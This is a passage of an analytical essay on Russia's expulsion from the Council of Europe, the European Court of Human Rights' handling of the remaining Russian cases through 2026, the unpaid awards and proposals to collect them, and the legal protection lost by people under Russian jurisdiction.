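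The objection shows that the Court's reading has consequences the Court did not discuss, but none of them affected Russia, which had been a party since 1998. A few extra years of obligations would do less harm than letting an expulsion end a state's obligations under the Convention at once. The ministers could then remove a population's legal protection within a day, in response to abuses by its own government. The Court's reading serves the treaty's purpose better, although it fits the text less neatly.

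### Whether expulsion should end the Convention at all

Mantilla Blanco objected more broadly to the third paragraph of Article 58, arguing that a penalty for violating human rights should not free the violator from its human rights obligations. He called it "bizarre" that expelling a state for such violations relieves it of its duties under the Convention, so that its future victims lose protection because of what their government has already done.

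He drew support from the general law of treaties. One party's serious breach of a treaty normally allows the others to suspend or end it. Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies such rules, makes an exception for provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. Governments agree to these provisions for the benefit of individuals, who should not lose their protection because a government has breached the treaty.

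The American Convention on Human Rights is a possible model. Only members of the Organization of American States can join it, but it has no clause that ends their obligations when they leave the organisation. In 2020 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that a state's duties under the treaty continue after it leaves. Mantilla Blanco thought that deleting Article 58(3) of the European Convention would bring it closer to this model, but accepted that the decision was political.

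Cowell largely rejects the existing rule because abuses committed after a state's expulsion escape the Court, and because citizens suffer from a punishment aimed at their government. The case he sets out for the rule is that a state remains answerable for what it did before its expulsion, that expulsion can punish the state by damaging its reputation, and that keeping a persistent violator as a party makes the treaty less valuable to everyone else. He would reserve expulsion for extreme cases and give it a clearer legal basis.

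Cowell also cites a narrower reading of the Vienna Convention by the lawyer Egon Schwelb. On this view, Article 60(5) prevents humanitarian treaties from ending immediately after a breach, but does not remove a state's right to leave under an exit clause. The Court's decision to keep the European Convention in force for Russia for six months partly addresses this concern, because people in Russia did not lose its protection immediately.

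Changing Article 58 would probably have done little for people in Russia. Russia wanted to leave the Convention, and the article's first paragraph allowed it to do so on six months' notice, whether or not it remained a member of the Council. Mantilla Blanco's proposal would matter if the ministers expelled a state whose government did not want to denounce the Convention, perhaps because many of its citizens valued the Court. The proposal would also require new arrangements for supervising judgments, since the expelled state would no longer have a seat on the Committee of Ministers.

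### How later judgments settled the Court's jurisdiction

The Court still had to justify ruling, after 16 September, on acts Russia had committed before that date. The European Commission of Human Rights had claimed this residual jurisdiction over Greece in 1970, but Greece had itself denounced the Convention, whereas Russia had been expelled from the Council. Article 58(2) preserves a state's responsibility after "such a denunciation", wording that suggests a voluntary act.

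Cowell found no evidence in the drafting records that anyone had considered expelled states. The British delegate proposed a denunciation clause on 4 August 1950, mainly because of a dispute over colonies. Three days later the ministers adopted a version with the notice period, the rule on past acts and the link to membership. Cowell warns that judges cannot use good faith to add obligations that a treaty does not contain. He still thinks the Convention can plausibly be read as keeping expelled states responsible for their past acts, given its purpose and the practice of other human rights courts. In 1999, for example, the Inter-American Court refused to let Peru stop a pending case by withdrawing its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

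The Grand Chamber, the Court's panel for its most important cases, held on 17 January 2023 in Fedotova and Others v. Russia that it had jurisdiction over a complaint that Russia gave same-sex couples no legal recognition. It relied on the second paragraph of Article 58, which Russia had accepted when it ratified the Convention. On 3 February the Court's registrar announced that the same rule applied after withdrawal from the Council, expulsion from it or denunciation of the Convention, so the dispute over how Russia had left no longer affected anyone's case.

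The Court has since dealt with the subject repeatedly, including in Svetova and Others v. Russia, Kogan and Others v. Russia, and the inter-state case Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, all listed in Lexploria's case-law index *Cessation of membership of the Council of Europe*. The cut-off date of 16 September 2022 is harder to apply to a continuing situation, such as the lack of legal recognition for same-sex couples in Fedotova. Russia was responsible for that situation until the cut-off, but the Court cannot rule on how the same policy affected couples afterwards.

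In a resolution of 5 September 2022, the European Court of Human Rights formally noted that the office of the Russian judge would cease to exist on 16 September, the cut-off date.

### Russia's law of June 2022

Russia had by then rejected the Court's timetable. On 7 June 2022 the State Duma, the lower house of its parliament, passed legislation to end the Court's jurisdiction in Russia. Under this legislation, Russian authorities would not enforce judgments that became final after 15 March 2022, the day of Russia's letter. Cowell calls the legislation symbolic because Russia had already made clear it would not cooperate.

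The new cut-off went much further than the 2015 law, which required the Constitutional Court to review judgments one at a time. It depended on when a judgment became final, not on when the violation took place, so it affected far more than violations from the six months between Russia's chosen date and the Court's. Russia would now enforce almost no judgments on the thousands of applications already pending.

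The law did not change Russia's international obligations, because a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach of a treaty. A prisoner whom the police had tortured in 2015 could still win his case in Strasbourg, but if the judgment became final after 15 March 2022, Russian law barred the authorities from enforcing it.

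## The Russian cases left at the Court, 2022 to 2026

Russia's law of June 2022 stopped Russian authorities from enforcing new judgments, but the Court could still deliver them. It had yet to rule on many complaints about events before 16 September 2022, when the Convention ceased to bind Russia. Kurnosov (2023) put the backlog at almost 17,000 cases and expected it to grow. New complaints about events before that date kept arriving because applicants first had to finish their cases in the Russian courts.

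### Judging a state that does not answer

Russia sent its last official letter to the Court on 28 March 2022, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative news site. The government announced that it would not comply with judgments issued after 16 March. Since then it has not answered the Court's requests, filed a defence or paid any compensation.

Under Rule 44C of the European Court of Human Rights' procedural rules, a state's failure to take part is not in itself a reason to drop a case, though judges may draw conclusions from it. The Court therefore went on sending Russia complaints and inviting it to reply. According to the Court's figures, it sent 306 complaints in 2022 and 9,418 in 2023. When Russia did not reply, the judges relied on the applicant's evidence and any other available material, but they still had to be satisfied that the evidence supported the complaint.

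The Court has also had no Russian judge since 16 September 2022, when the last one, Mikhail Lobov, lost his post. The Convention requires a judge for the accused state to sit whenever a chamber of seven or the Grand Chamber of 17 hears a case, so the Court's president has named another of its judges to sit as the judge for Russia. Committees of three, which decide cases on settled points of law, do not need a national judge.

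Russia lost almost every case that reached a judgment. The Court found at least one violation in 216 of its 217 Russian judgments in 2023, and in 153 of 156 in 2025, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Russia* (2026), a statistical profile. The lack of a defence explains only a little of this, because Russia lost nearly as often in 2021, when it still defended itself. Weak complaints seldom reach a judgment. In 2025 single judges, who deal with clearly inadmissible complaints, rejected or struck out 836 applications against Russia.

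### How the Court cleared the backlog

At the 2023 rate of 217 judgments a year, the Court would have needed more than seventy years to issue a separate judgment on every complaint in the backlog. It grouped the complaints instead. Maxim Olenichev, one of the applicants' lawyers interviewed in Meduza's *Europe’s human rights court drops 879 Russian complaints*, says the Court tried to group them around the most sensitive subjects, including the persecution of politicians and activists and the labelling of organisations as "foreign agents", "undesirable" or "extremist".

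Cases of wider importance went to a chamber or the Grand Chamber. Mediafax's *CEDO închide 879 de dosare individuale împotriva Rusiei*, a Romanian news report on the Court's statement, counts more than 60 of them, covering over 600 applications. In July 2023, for example, a chamber ruled on the investigation into the murder of Boris Nemtsov, an opposition leader shot near the Kremlin in 2015. In February 2026, another chamber ruled on Alexei Navalny's imprisonment in 2021, which the Court had tried to stop with its interim order. Navalny had died in prison two years earlier. The Court lists both cases among its findings that Russia violated the right to life.

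The Court could also join many similar complaints to one prominent case, as it did when it joined 161 other applications to one from the newspaper Novaya Gazeta (McGonagle 2025, *European Court of Human Rights*). The applications concerned the rules Russia introduced to restrict reporting and criticism around the time of the full-scale invasion. The Court could rule on them only because it had held that the Convention bound Russia for six months after the expulsion.

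Committees of three judges handled most of the rest in very short rulings. In one on freedom of assembly, the European Court of Human Rights joined the applications, confirmed in a single sentence that the facts predated 16 September 2022, and listed the awards in a table based on earlier cases. Olenichev says that recent rulings of this kind have no more than 15 paragraphs. The 217 judgments of 2023 settled 4,466 applications, an average of about twenty each.

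The Court's backlog figures exclude complaints about armed conflict. The Insider reports that about 15,800 other complaints were pending in September 2022 and 2,100 more arrived later, for a total of about 17,900. The Court decided about 14,500 by judgment and rejected or struck out about 2,500. That leaves roughly 900, which matches the 879 that remained in July 2026, allowing for rounding.

The Court's annual statistics offer a rough check, although they include conflict cases.

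| Period | Applications decided by judgment | Applications rejected or struck out |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,466 | 833 |
| 2024 | 6,736 | 738 |
| 2025 | 1,822 | 1,017 |
| January to July 2026 | 313 | 201 |
| Total | 13,337 | 2,789 |

The total for judgments is about 1,200 below 14,500, and rulings from the last months of 2022 could account for the difference. The total for rejections is higher than 2,500, presumably because it includes complaints about armed conflict. The table also shows that output fell sharply after 2024, by which time the Court had dealt with most of the complaints it could group.

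### Lebedeva and Others v. Russia

On 7 July 2026 the Court unanimously struck the remaining 879 applications from its list in *Lebedeva and Others v. Russia*, a decision it published on 3 September. According to Amnesty International's *Russia* (2026), the Court acknowledged that the complaints contained potentially well-founded allegations. It did not find them inadmissible or unfounded.

Article 37 of the Convention allows the Court to strike out an application if the applicant no longer wants to pursue it, if the dispute has been resolved, or if continuing is no longer justified "for any other reason". The first ground is routine. In February 2026, the European Court of Human Rights (2026) used it to close several applications after the applicants had stopped replying to letters. The Lebedeva applicants had not abandoned their cases and Russia had not settled them, so the Court relied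 on the much vaguer third ground.

The Court gave several reasons. In *Обжаловаться поздно*, the Russian business daily Kommersant quotes it as saying that examining the cases individually would take significant resources when it had already dealt with the main Convention issues. The Court added that individual judgments currently bring applicants limited practical benefit, because Russia does not pay. Kommersant's *ЕСПЧ прекратил рассмотрение почти 900 исков от россиян* quotes a statement from the Court's press service that complaints against other states might need the same resources. According to The Insider, the Court also noted that Russia's refusal to cooperate and the poor prospects of enforcement were not the only grounds. It needed that qualification because, under its own rules, a state's silence alone is not enough reason to stop examining a case.

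The decision is final, but Article 37 lets the Court restore an application if circumstances justify it. The Insider gives the example of Russia returning to the Convention and cooperating again. Maria Babaeva, a lawyer interviewed by Kommersant, warned that this does not guarantee anyone a hearing.

More than 1,500 people and organisations had brought the 879 applications. Navalny and the businessman Pyotr Ofitserov had complained about their second conviction for embezzlement from a state timber company. The Court had ruled against the first conviction in 2016, but a Russian court convicted them again the next year, which kept Navalny out of the 2018 presidential election. Gennady Gudkov, a former member of parliament, had been waiting since 2013 for a ruling on the loss of his seat.

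Other applicants were much less well known. Memorial's *We Are Outraged by the ECHR’s Decision to Strike Out 879 Applications* (2026) lists victims of bombing in the second Chechen war, villagers from Vremenny in Dagestan whose homes the authorities destroyed during a 2014 counter-terrorism operation, and relatives of a Syrian man tortured and killed in 2017 by fighters from the Russian mercenary group Wagner. In one application, 297 survivors and bereaved relatives from the 2004 school siege in Beslan complained that Russia had not carried out an earlier judgment about the siege. Their case would have been hard to win even in normal times, because supervising compliance is mainly the job of the Committee of Ministers.

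### The case against the decision

Memorial's main objection is that saving resources cannot by itself override Article 37, under which the Court must continue with a case "if respect for human rights" so requires. Amnesty adds that neither Russia's defiance nor the absence of new legal questions justifies denying victims a hearing. It wants the Court to reverse the decision and member governments to give the Court enough money and staff. The Free Russia Foundation also asked the judges to reconsider.

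*The ECHR Has Abandoned Russians Who Are Victims of Their Own Government*, an opinion article (Vaipan and Sekretaryova, 2026), calls the decision unprecedented in international justice, but the Court had used the same provision on a much larger scale in Burmych and Others v. Ukraine (2017). There it struck out more than 12,000 applications from people whom Ukraine had failed to pay what its own courts had awarded. Those applications all raised a problem on which the Court had already ruled in a pilot judgment, and it left the Committee of Ministers to secure a remedy for everyone affected. The Lebedeva applicants have no such judgment to rely on, and their government does not respond to the Committee.

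The Court had grouped its backlog by category, and Olenichev says the 879 complaints were the ones that did not fit any. So people with unusual complaints got no finding or award, although people whose complaints resembled hundreds of others got both. The Court said the remaining complaints raised no issue of particular importance for Russia's responsibility or for the Court's case law. Olenichev disputes this in Mediapool's *Съдът в Страсбург прекрати 879 жалби срещу Русия заради липса на ресурси*, a Bulgarian news report. His examples include the regional politician Lev Shlosberg, who lost his seat in the Pskov assembly in 2015, and people denied access to secret police archives on Soviet-era repression.

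The Court's argument about resources is strong if each complaint needed a full judgment. At the 2025 rate of 156 Russian judgments a year, 879 more would take over five and a half years, and people complaining about other states would wait longer. Russia also no longer contributes to the Court's budget. Olenichev suspects that this was the main reason, since other governments could ask why they were paying for Russian cases.

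He thinks the Court could have issued 15-paragraph rulings instead. Such rulings are quick because earlier judgments have settled the law and often established a pattern of abuse. A short ruling on an unusual complaint would be less reliable, because the judges would have to work out what happened from one side's papers. But Amnesty's list of subjects includes fair trials, freedom of expression and prison conditions, on which the Court has decided many Russian cases. The Court could probably have issued short findings on many of the 879 and struck out only those that needed a real investigation.

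Russia's exit cannot explain the whole delay. The oldest complaint dates from September 2007, more than fourteen years before the expulsion. For most of that time Russia answered the Court's letters and usually paid compensation. Memorial blames the Court for failing to decide such cases in time and then using the changed circumstances to avoid deciding them at all.

The applicants' lawyers disagree about how useful a judgment would have been. Olenichev says that applicants can use one to support a claim for asylum or a humanitarian visa, and that unpaid awards gather interest. Vadim Prokhorov, who represented Gudkov, says that money was never the main purpose, since awards are usually small. He expects that the Court will eventually have to return to these cases. A lawyer still working in Russia told Meduza anonymously that the rulings make no practical difference, and had never seen an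 asylum claim decided by one. The lawyer was still deeply disappointed, because the Court had refused even to declare that Russia had violated anyone's rights.

One of the applicants, Ivan Zhdanov, the former director of Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, defended the Court. He wrote that a court cannot be objective when one of the two opposing sides sends no arguments and ignores the result. His point applies equally to the 14,500 applications the Court did decide without Russia and to the conflict cases it is keeping.

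### The cases about armed conflict

About 5,700 individual complaints remain. Roughly 150 concern Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, and nearly all the rest concern Ukraine. According to Mediafax, the Court gives them priority and has set up a special unit to process them faster. Most new Russian cases now concern armed conflict. The Court assigned about 5,800 new Russian applications to judges between January 2023 and July 2026, while only about 2,100 of those filed since September 2022 were unrelated to armed conflict.

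Two of the cases that the European Court of Human Rights has sent to the Russian government were brought by 111 Ukrainian civilians whom Russian soldiers held in a school basement in March 2022. According to the Court's *Menyaylo and Others v. Russia and Lepekha and Others v. Russia*, the applicants allege that the soldiers used the school as a military base and the civilians as human shields, and kept them there for almost a month in conditions that led to eleven deaths.

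Governments have also brought cases. The Grand Chamber ruled for Ukraine over Crimea on 25 June 2024. Mykola Hnatovskyi, the Ukrainian judge at the Court, told RBC-Ukraine that it had found, among other things, a pattern of persecution of religious leaders outside the Russian Orthodox Church. Russia had brought its own case against Ukraine in 2021. *European Court of Human Rights strikes down Russia's claims against Ukraine* (Fornusek, 2023) reports that the Court struck out that case in July 2023 after Russia stopped corresponding.

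The largest judgment so far is Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, which the Grand Chamber delivered on 9 July 2025. It combined three Ukrainian applications with one from the Netherlands. The Ukrainian part covers the conflict in eastern Ukraine from 2014 and the full-scale invasion up to 16 September 2022. The Court found a pattern of violations of many Convention articles.

The Dutch application concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The Court found that Russia had violated the right to life, the ban on inhuman treatment and the right to an effective remedy. The finding of inhuman treatment concerned the victims' relatives, who had suffered for years while Russia denied involvement and obstructed efforts to establish the truth.

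In July 2025 the Court postponed deciding how much Russia should pay, and separated the MH17 claims from the Ukrainian ones so that it could examine them on their own. Four inter-state cases brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands are still before it.

The anonymous lawyer told Meduza that the Court's reasoning in Lebedeva would apply to the conflict cases too, since Russia ignores those as well, but that dropping them would look bad. Better reasons for treating the conflict cases differently are that they concern killing and detention on a huge scale, and that the law on a state's responsibility for what its army does abroad is less settled than the law on prison conditions.

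But the line the Court drew also follows Russia's borders. The Court kept complaints about Russian military action in Ukraine and Georgia, and about territory that Russia controls outside its recognised frontiers. It struck out complaints from people bombed in Chechnya, who were also victims of a war but lived in Russia. The Team Against Torture, a Russian organisation, called the decision discriminatory.

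### The unpaid awards

By October 2026 Russia owed more than €3.3 billion in just satisfaction, including interest, under over 1,700 final judgments. EJIL: Talk!'s *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (2026), a post on an international law blog by Grigory Vaypan, who also co-wrote the opinion article against the Lebedeva decision, divides the more than 50,000 people owed money into three groups:

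- About 30,000 are Georgians covered by three inter-state cases.
- About 18,000 are applicants from Russia.
- About 2,000 are Moldovans with cases about Transnistria, a breakaway region that Russia supports.

The blocked Yukos award, more than €1.8 billion before later interest, probably makes up over half of what Russia owes under the Court's judgments. Most individuals are owed far less. In the first Georgian case, the Court awarded €2,000 to each person Russia had unlawfully expelled, and €10,000 to €15,000 to each of those also detained in degrading conditions.

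Some Russian reports give much lower totals. Kommersant put the debt at more than €315 million in one article on the Lebedeva decision and more than €74 million in another. The higher figure may cover only awards to individuals since September 2022, which would leave out Yukos.

These figures exclude claims arising from Russia's aggression against Ukraine. The Assembly expects that future awards could reach "billions, tens of billions, or hundreds of billions of euros".

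### The Assembly's plan to collect the money

The Committee of Ministers still supervises judgments against Russia, but with little effect. The first case in the Council of Europe's *Table of cases and groups of cases concerning the Russian Federation* (2025), prepared for a meeting that March, concerns delays in reviewing a convicted prisoner's psychiatric detention. The judgment became final in June 2021, but the table gives no date for any information received. EJIL: Talk! describes the ministers' response to unpaid awards as "muted" and largely limited to stocktaking.

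On 30 September 2026, the Assembly called this insufficient when it adopted Resolution 2678, which sets out its position, and Recommendation 2315, which asks the ministers to act. EJIL: Talk! reports that no Council of Europe body had previously endorsed concrete proposals for enforcing the Court's awards against a state unwilling to pay. The Assembly proposed two methods, building on earlier work by the Council's committee of government legal advisers.

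One proposal is a special fund, for which the Council of Europe would set up a body to recover Russian state property and distribute the proceeds to people who had won cases against Russia at the Court. Memorial had already proposed something similar. The Assembly's first draft covered only the inter-state cases brought by Ukraine, but an amendment extended the fund to every case against Russia.

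The other is enforcement through national courts. A successful applicant would ask a court in a country where Russia owns property to seize enough of it to cover the award.

The central bank's reserves are by far the largest pool of Russian state property in the West. Western governments have blocked about €260 billion of them since 2022, nearly eighty times what Russia owes under existing judgments. The Assembly wants to reserve this money for future awards to Ukraine. The amendment gives Russian, Georgian and Moldovan applicants a right to claim from the fund, but it is therefore unclear what other property would be used to pay them.

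State immunity is the main legal obstacle to both methods. International law generally prevents one country from seizing another's public property, and it protects central bank reserves especially strongly. Blocking the reserves would not permanently take them from Russia, but using them to pay victims would. EJIL: Talk! argues that the Court's judgments offer the strongest legal basis yet for paying victims from the reserves, because Russia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. That would distinguish the plan from a confiscation based only on the decision of governments hostile to Russia. But under the usual rules on immunity, a state that accepts a court's jurisdiction does not thereby agree to the seizure of its property.

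Applicants would also face difficulty in national courts, because the Convention obliges the losing state to comply with a judgment but does not require courts in other countries to enforce an award as they would their own. Many governments would probably have to change their laws first. The plan for Ukraine also depends on awards that the Court has not yet made. A separate claims commission for Ukraine, which governments agreed in December 2025 to create, may need the same money.

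The ministers do not have to follow the Assembly's recommendation, and no reply from them had been found by the end of October 2026. If they created the fund, the Lebedeva applicants could claim nothing from it, because the Court struck out their cases without awarding them anything. But they would have a good argument for asking the Court to restore their cases. One of the Court's reasons for striking them out was that a judgment would bring little practical benefit, and a working fund would remove that reason.

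## What people in Russia lost

Nobody can take Russia to the European Court of Human Rights over anything it has done since 16 September 2022. The Court kept jurisdiction over earlier events, but if Russian guards torture a prisoner today, neither he nor another government can bring a case there.

Lev Shlosberg, a politician, lost his seat in the Pskov regional assembly in 2015. His complaint about this was among the 879 that the Court struck out in 2026. According to the Free Russia Foundation, a Russian court has also sentenced him to 11 years in prison for speaking out against the war in Ukraine, and he cannot challenge that sentence in Strasbourg.

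### Who lost protection

*The Exclusion of Russia from Council of Europe* (Kowalski 2024) puts the number of people affected at 144 million, Russia's whole population, but gives no source. The figure fits Russia's 2021 census, which counted 147.2 million people, or about 144.7 million without annexed Crimea. A round figure of 140 million would be slightly low.

About 140 million people in Russia could have complained to the European Court of Human Rights, but very few ever did. The Court received about 10,000 complaints a year, or roughly one for every 14,000 inhabitants. But a judgment that changed a law could also help people who had never heard of the Court.

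Foreigners in Russia lost the same right as Russians, because Article 1 of the Convention obliges a state to protect "everyone within their jurisdiction". One of them is Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher whom a Moscow court convicted of breaking the law on "foreign agents". Russia had not previously used that offence against foreign nationals, according to *Situation of human rights in the Russian Federation* (Katzarova, 2025), a report to the United Nations. Others are foreign men whom recruiters tricked or forced into the Russian army. Kenya alone has reported more than 1,000 such recruits, according to *Katsarova* (Fakti.bg, 2026), a Bulgarian news report on a later UN report by the same expert.

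The Court also holds a state responsible for foreign territory that the state effectively controls. People in the occupied parts of Ukraine could therefore complain about Russia, but they too have lost that right for acts after the cut-off. There is no reliable count of the people living there. Ukraine is still a party to the Convention, but it can do little about what Russian forces do in places it does not control. Ukrainian authorities say that 438 Ukrainian detainees have died in Russian captivity, Fakti.bg reports.

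Between 650,000 and 900,000 people left Russia after February 2022, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. Those who live in a Council of Europe country have the Convention's protection against that country, and can ask the Court to stop it from sending them back to Russia. They cannot complain to the Court about what Russian courts do to them while they are abroad. Russian courts convicted 157 people in their absence in 2025, up from four in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Briefing Paper on the Human Rights Situation in the Russian Federation* (2026) describes a law of August 2026 that lets the authorities freeze the bank accounts of exiles convicted of certain offences and refuse to renew their passports.

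### What the Court had offered them

By 2021 some parts of the protection worked well and others had largely failed.

| Part of the remedy | How well it worked by 2021 | For acts after 16 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of a violation | Reliable, but often after years of waiting | None |
| Money | Russia usually paid individuals, but refused some very large awards | None |
| Urgent orders | Some effect on deportations, none for Navalny or Memorial | None against Russia |
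| Pressure for legal reform | Slow progress on prison conditions and unpaid court awards, almost none on Chechnya or political cases | None from new judgments |
| Record for asylum claims | Available, though lawyers dispute its value | Only judgments about earlier events |

A finding of a violation was the benefit of going to the Court that Russia could do least to prevent. Kowalski reports that by the end of 2021 the Court had found 6,910 violations by Russia, most often of the right to liberty. Memorial argues that a finding is worth having even if the government ignores it, because it officially recognises what happened to the victim and leaves a record for future democratic reforms.

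The Court's urgent orders mattered most to people facing deportation to a country where they risked torture. Russian authorities often postponed extraditions in response, but the orders could be evaded. In one case, the Court had told Russia not to extradite a Tajik man, but kidnappers seized him in Moscow and put him on a plane to Tajikistan. In Savriddin Dzhurayev v. Russia (2013), the Court found that they could not have done so without the involvement of Russian officials.

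The Court's record on Russia has survived the expulsion better than the other parts of its work. The Court ruled against Russia's "foreign agents" law in October 2024 and against its wartime censorship laws in February 2025, and Katzarova cites both judgments in support of her own findings. The judgments can still help people Russia prosecutes under those laws, but they will become less useful as the laws change. Until October 2025, for example, prosecutors generally needed two earlier misdemeanour convictions to bring a criminal case against a "foreign agent". They now need only one, according to Human Rights Watch, and the Court will never assess that change.

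### Repression since September 2022

The UN Human Rights Council created the post of special rapporteur on Russia in October 2022. According to the latest figures from Mariana Katzarova, who holds the post, 4,968 people in Russia had faced criminal prosecution for political reasons by September 2026, and 2,178 of them were in custody. UA.News' *The Kremlin Persecutes Opponents Not Only in Russia* (2026) reports that the average prison term in such cases has risen to about 11 years, from less than seven in 2021. Convictions for treason and espionage rose by 30% in 2025, to 468, and there were no acquittals.

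Memorial, which reviews each case before it recognises someone as a political prisoner, has a shorter list. The list had 1,715 names in July 2026, up from 997 a year earlier, according to Human Rights Watch. Both counts are probably too low, since courts hear many treason cases behind closed doors.

People in Russia can receive long sentences for social media posts. In June 2026 a Moscow court sentenced Maksim Kruglov, a deputy head of the opposition party Yabloko, to seven years for two posts, one of which cited UN figures on civilian deaths in the Ukrainian city of Mariupol.

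Katzarova documented at least 258 cases of torture in 2024 and 2025 by police, prison staff or inmates acting on their orders. In 2024 Russian courts convicted only ten people under the country's torture provisions. Magomed Magomedov, a 26-year-old from Dagestan, reported that two police officers near Moscow had given him electric shocks and raped him with a broom handle in January 2025. Forensic evidence supports his account, but the authorities had not opened an investigation by the time of Katzarova's report. Under the Convention, that failure to investigate would itself have been a violation.

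The authorities have also targeted people who could help victims bring a case. In January 2025 a court imprisoned three of Navalny's lawyers. In April 2026 Russia's Supreme Court banned Memorial as "extremist", and the ban extended to OVD-Info, which defended arrested protesters and has had to stop giving legal help. Prosecutors have outlawed Stichting Justice Initiative and the European Prison Litigation Network, two foreign organisations that took Russian cases to Strasbourg. Even if Russia accepted the Court again, victims would struggle to find anyone to represent them.

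### Prison inspections

After its expulsion, Russia stayed in the European Convention for the Prevention of Torture, a Council of Europe human rights treaty that lets a committee of experts visit any place where a state holds people against their will. On 30 October 2025, Russia gave notice that it would leave this treaty too, on 1 November 2026.

According to the Council of Europe (2025), its anti-torture committee made 30 visits to Russia between 1998 and 2021, but Russia allowed it to publish only four of its reports. *Russia to Quit Europe's Anti-Torture Convention* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that the Russian group Crew Against Torture nevertheless credits the convention with easing overcrowding, improving conditions in penal colonies and better protecting some inmates. Most of that benefit had gone before Russia gave notice that it was leaving the convention. The EU's diplomatic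 service said in September 2025 that Russia was not allowing any monitoring visits.

Russia said it withdrew from the European Convention for the Prevention of Torture because the Council had blocked the election of a new Russian member of the convention's committee, leaving the country unrepresented since 2023. JURIST's *Russia withdraws from European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* notes that Russia is still a party to the UN treaty against torture but has not signed the additional protocol that provides for prison inspections. No outside body now has the right to inspect Russian prisons.

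### The moratorium on executions

Russia has not brought back the death penalty, although Kowalski expected it to. Hands Off Cain, a group that campaigns against capital punishment, records no executions in Russia between 2000 and 2026.

The moratorium on executions has already survived serious pressure to lift it. In March 2024 gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow, and members of parliament called for executions to resume (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Off with their heads*, 2024). In June the Constitutional Court's chairman, Valery Zorkin, wrote that the court considered resuming executions inadmissible under the present constitution (Interfax's *Russian Constitutional Court convinced death penalty is inadmissible*). When a state pollster found 49% of Russians in favour of the death penalty and 26% against, the president's spokesman said the Kremlin was not discussing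 lifting the moratorium (TASS's *Kremlin not discussing lifting moratorium on death penalty*).

Zorkin's reliance on the constitution matters because the exit weakened the court's older argument. In its 2009 ruling, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Court Ruling Shelves Death Penalty*, the court said that Russia must not violate the essence of Protocol No. 6 until it "officially announces that it will not be a participant". Russia can no longer ratify the protocol because only Council of Europe members can do so. The moratorium now depends on judges and a president who could change their minds without breaking any promise to the Council.

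### How much of this the expulsion caused

The war explains far more of the repression than the expulsion does. Russia's parliament passed the main censorship laws on 4 March 2022, twelve days before the ministers expelled Russia, when the Convention still fully bound the country. By then Navalny was already in prison and Russian courts had ordered Memorial's dissolution. Katzarova, quoted by UA.News, also points to the war, which she says now "justifies intensified repression at home". Membership had not prevented the first wave of repression, so it would probably not have prevented the rest.

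The war also makes it hard to judge what has happened in areas where the Court once had some influence, such as prison conditions. Russia has recruited about 200,000 inmates to fight since 2022, Katzarova reports, and has reportedly closed nearly 80 of its 900 penal institutions. Prisons may therefore have become less crowded for reasons unrelated to human rights.

The legal loss is easier to trace, but the expulsion was only one of its causes. Russia had already given notice that it would leave. If it would have left anyway, the expulsion shortened the protection of people there by three and a half months at most, and possibly not at all.

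It is less certain that Russia was bound to leave. It had stayed in 2019 when the Assembly gave way, and in 2022 it gave notice only when expulsion was likely. If the ministers had stopped at suspension, Russia might have remained a member without a seat, and its people could have continued to complain to the European Court of Human Rights. But its politicians were already talking about the advantages of leaving, and a government that would not end the war was unlikely to get its seat back.

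The expulsion probably mattered most in cases with no political importance, such as those of prisoners in overcrowded cells or pensioners waiting for money a court had awarded them. The Russian compensation laws that the Court had prompted did not lapse with the expulsion. But if Russian judges now award too little or reject good claims, claimants have no outside court to turn to.

### The substitutes

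The nearest equivalent to the Court is the UN Human Rights Committee, which is separate from the Human Rights Council. Its 18 independent experts monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lists similar rights to the Convention. Russia has accepted individual complaints to the committee since the early 1990s, so anyone under Russian jurisdiction can still complain about new abuses after trying the Russian courts. The committee can state that Russia has violated the Covenant, call for compensation, and ask Russia to delay a deportation or an execution while it considers the case.

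The UN Human Rights Committee's conclusions carry less legal weight than the Court's judgments. It does not normally set an amount of compensation, and no equivalent of the Committee of Ministers presses governments to comply. The Covenant also has no general right to property, a right the Court had found Russia to have violated 688 times by the end of 2021, according to Kowalski's figures. Russia can end the complaints procedure on three months' notice, half what the Convention requires. Russians could already use this procedure before 2022, so it has not replaced anything they lost.

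The UN special rapporteur on Russia is a new safeguard. The day after the expulsion, the Human Rights House Foundation (2022) called for independent monitoring of abuses inside Russia, and the UN created the post about seven months later. The rapporteur explained in The Moscow Times' *Despite Deteriorating Rights in Russia, UN Rapporteur Still Believes in Dialogue* (2025) that her task is to report on the country. She also writes to the Russian government about individuals, including Magomedov. Russia does not cooperate with her, so she relies on other sources, including victims, lawyers and journalists, and she consulted more than 200 organisations and individuals for her 2025 report. She can supply much of the general evidence that an asylum claim needs, but she cannot give a binding ruling in anyone's case. Her post also lasts only as long as the Human Rights Council keeps renewing it.

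Universal jurisdiction allows one country's courts to try crimes such as torture and war crimes committed in another. It offers a few victims the punishment of the person responsible, which the Court could never offer. In January 2022, for example, a German court sentenced a former Syrian intelligence officer to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity in a Damascus prison. He had come to Germany as a refugee. A Russian prison guard who stays in Russia is unlikely to face such a trial, and universal jurisdiction does not help someone with an unfair conviction or an unpaid pension.

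In October 2025 the Assembly decided to create a platform for dialogue with Russian democratic forces, meaning exiled opponents of the government. Participants must support Ukraine's territorial integrity and the Council's values. They can put their views to European parliamentarians, including on the treatment of political prisoners and exiles, but the platform cannot examine complaints against Russia. Involvement in exile politics is also risky for people inside Russia. Fakti.bg reports that Russia has designated the Anti-War Committee, a prominent group of exiled opponents, as a terrorist organisation, which exposes its supporters and donors to prosecution.

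### Whether the expulsion punished the victims

Many people who condemned the invasion still regretted what the exit did to Russians. A March 2022 newspaper column by the American law professor Kahn, *Russia’s withdrawal from the Council of Europe is a loss of hope*, called it "the snuffing out of hope" for millions of them. Kahn acknowledged that Russia had joined too early and had later fought its neighbours and defied the Court. But he argued that membership had opened its legal system to outside inspection, and that Russia had made some reforms and, to many sceptics' surprise, paid what it owed. He thought isolation would do more harm. The international lawyer Jannika Jahn also called Russia's exclusion a setback for human rights.

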